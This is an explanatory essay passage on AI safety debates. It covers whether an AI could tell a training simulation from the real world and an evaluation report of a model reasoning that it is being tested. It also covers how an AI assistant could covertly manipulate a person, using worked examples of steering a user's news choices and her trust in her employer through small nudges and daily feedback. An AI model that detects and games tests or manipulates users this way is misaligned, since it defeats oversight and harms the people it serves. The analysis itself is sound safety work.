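Some AI researchers have proposed encouraging an AI to suspect that it is in a simulation. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could never be sure that it had reached the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the AI would easily recognise the real world because it contains far more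 computing power than the AI needs and a full explanation of how the AI came to exist. They add that the AI could make a brilliant trade on the stock market and watch a billion human trades respond over the next day, which would be very hard for its makers to fake.

These tests work against simulations we could build, but not against simulators with planet-sized computers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI has no particular reason to think such simulators care how it treats us. The simulators might equally well object if it spared us. This is also a problem for Christiano's argument, because a predictor that can't tell what its simulators want can't adjust its predictions to please them.

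AI systems already notice some artificial situations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5, in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the model "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changes its approach. This shows that a model can change its behaviour based on an inference about where its data come from. It isn't evidence that the model has inferred that someone outside our universe is simulating it, since tests are common and its training data probably describe them.

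Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model's data could also come from other AI systems with aims of their own. If someone asks a model to continue a research paper dated 2040, the model may infer that an AI wrote the paper and imitate that AI, including any harmful intentions it predicts the AI would have. They suggest choosing the prompt and other conditions so that the model predicts a human author instead. This risk requires far fewer assumptions than Christiano's, because AI systems already write text.

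### Can chaos protect us from manipulation?

A predictive AI might also use its predictions to influence people. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI on an isolated computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends with the AI able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because something in the chain will be chaotic.

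If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of going as intended, the whole plan has about a 12 per cent chance of working. If each step has a 51 per cent chance, the plan will work about once in 700,000 attempts.

AI Impacts also applies the argument to influencing one person. A superintelligence might copy Ruth's brain, try thousands of messages on the copy, and send the real Ruth whichever worked best. The method fails if chaos soon makes the copy behave differently from Ruth. Heninger and Johnson conclude that unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over people. AI Impacts suggests comparing such control with the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but had not done so.

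Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more broadly that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones, for which everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They therefore think that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and chief executives may have got their jobs partly through charm.

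An AI could also influence Ruth without an exact copy of her. Suppose an AI assistant offers her two news stories three times a day and tries to steer her towards the one more favourable to a certain company. The headlines it chooses raise the chance that she picks that story from 50 to 51 per cent, so it can still barely predict any single choice. After 100 choices, the chance that she has picked the favourable story more than half the time is 54 per cent. This rises to 73 per cent after 1,000 choices and 98 per cent after 10,000, which takes about nine years.

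This calculation treats the choices as independent. The effect is small even when it is nearly certain. On average, Ruth reads 5,100 favourable stories instead of 5,000, which might not change her opinion of the company. But an assistant that did the same to ten million people could get a million extra favourable readings for every ten choices each person made, even if it couldn't predict any of them well.

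Feedback makes a small edge much more useful. Suppose each of the AI's 20 steps has a 51 per cent chance of working. If the AI can see whether each step has worked and retry the ones that fail, it needs about 39 tries at single steps on average. Otherwise it needs about 700,000 attempts at the whole plan. Saving the simulated Edward Pell after each correct character helped his simulator in the same way. But the AI can't restore Ruth to how she was before a failed attempt, and if she catches it lying, she may never listen to it again.

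Correction also stops unpredictable changes from adding up. Suppose Ruth's trust in her employer moves up or down by one point a day at random. After 400 days, it will typically have moved about 20 points, in a direction nobody could have predicted. Now suppose an AI talks to her every day, finds out how much she trusts the firm, and closes a tenth of the gap between that and the level it wants. Her trust will typically stay within two or three points of the target for as long as the conversations continue, without the AI ever having to predict the next day's change.

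The tenth is an invented figure, and a real person might be much harder to influence. Even so, the example shows why chaos offers only limited protection. Chaos prevents an AI from predicting how one sentence said to Ruth today will affect what she does in ten years, but an assistant she consults every morning doesn't need to predict that far ahead. Taking away its access to her would protect her more than the chaos in her brain does.
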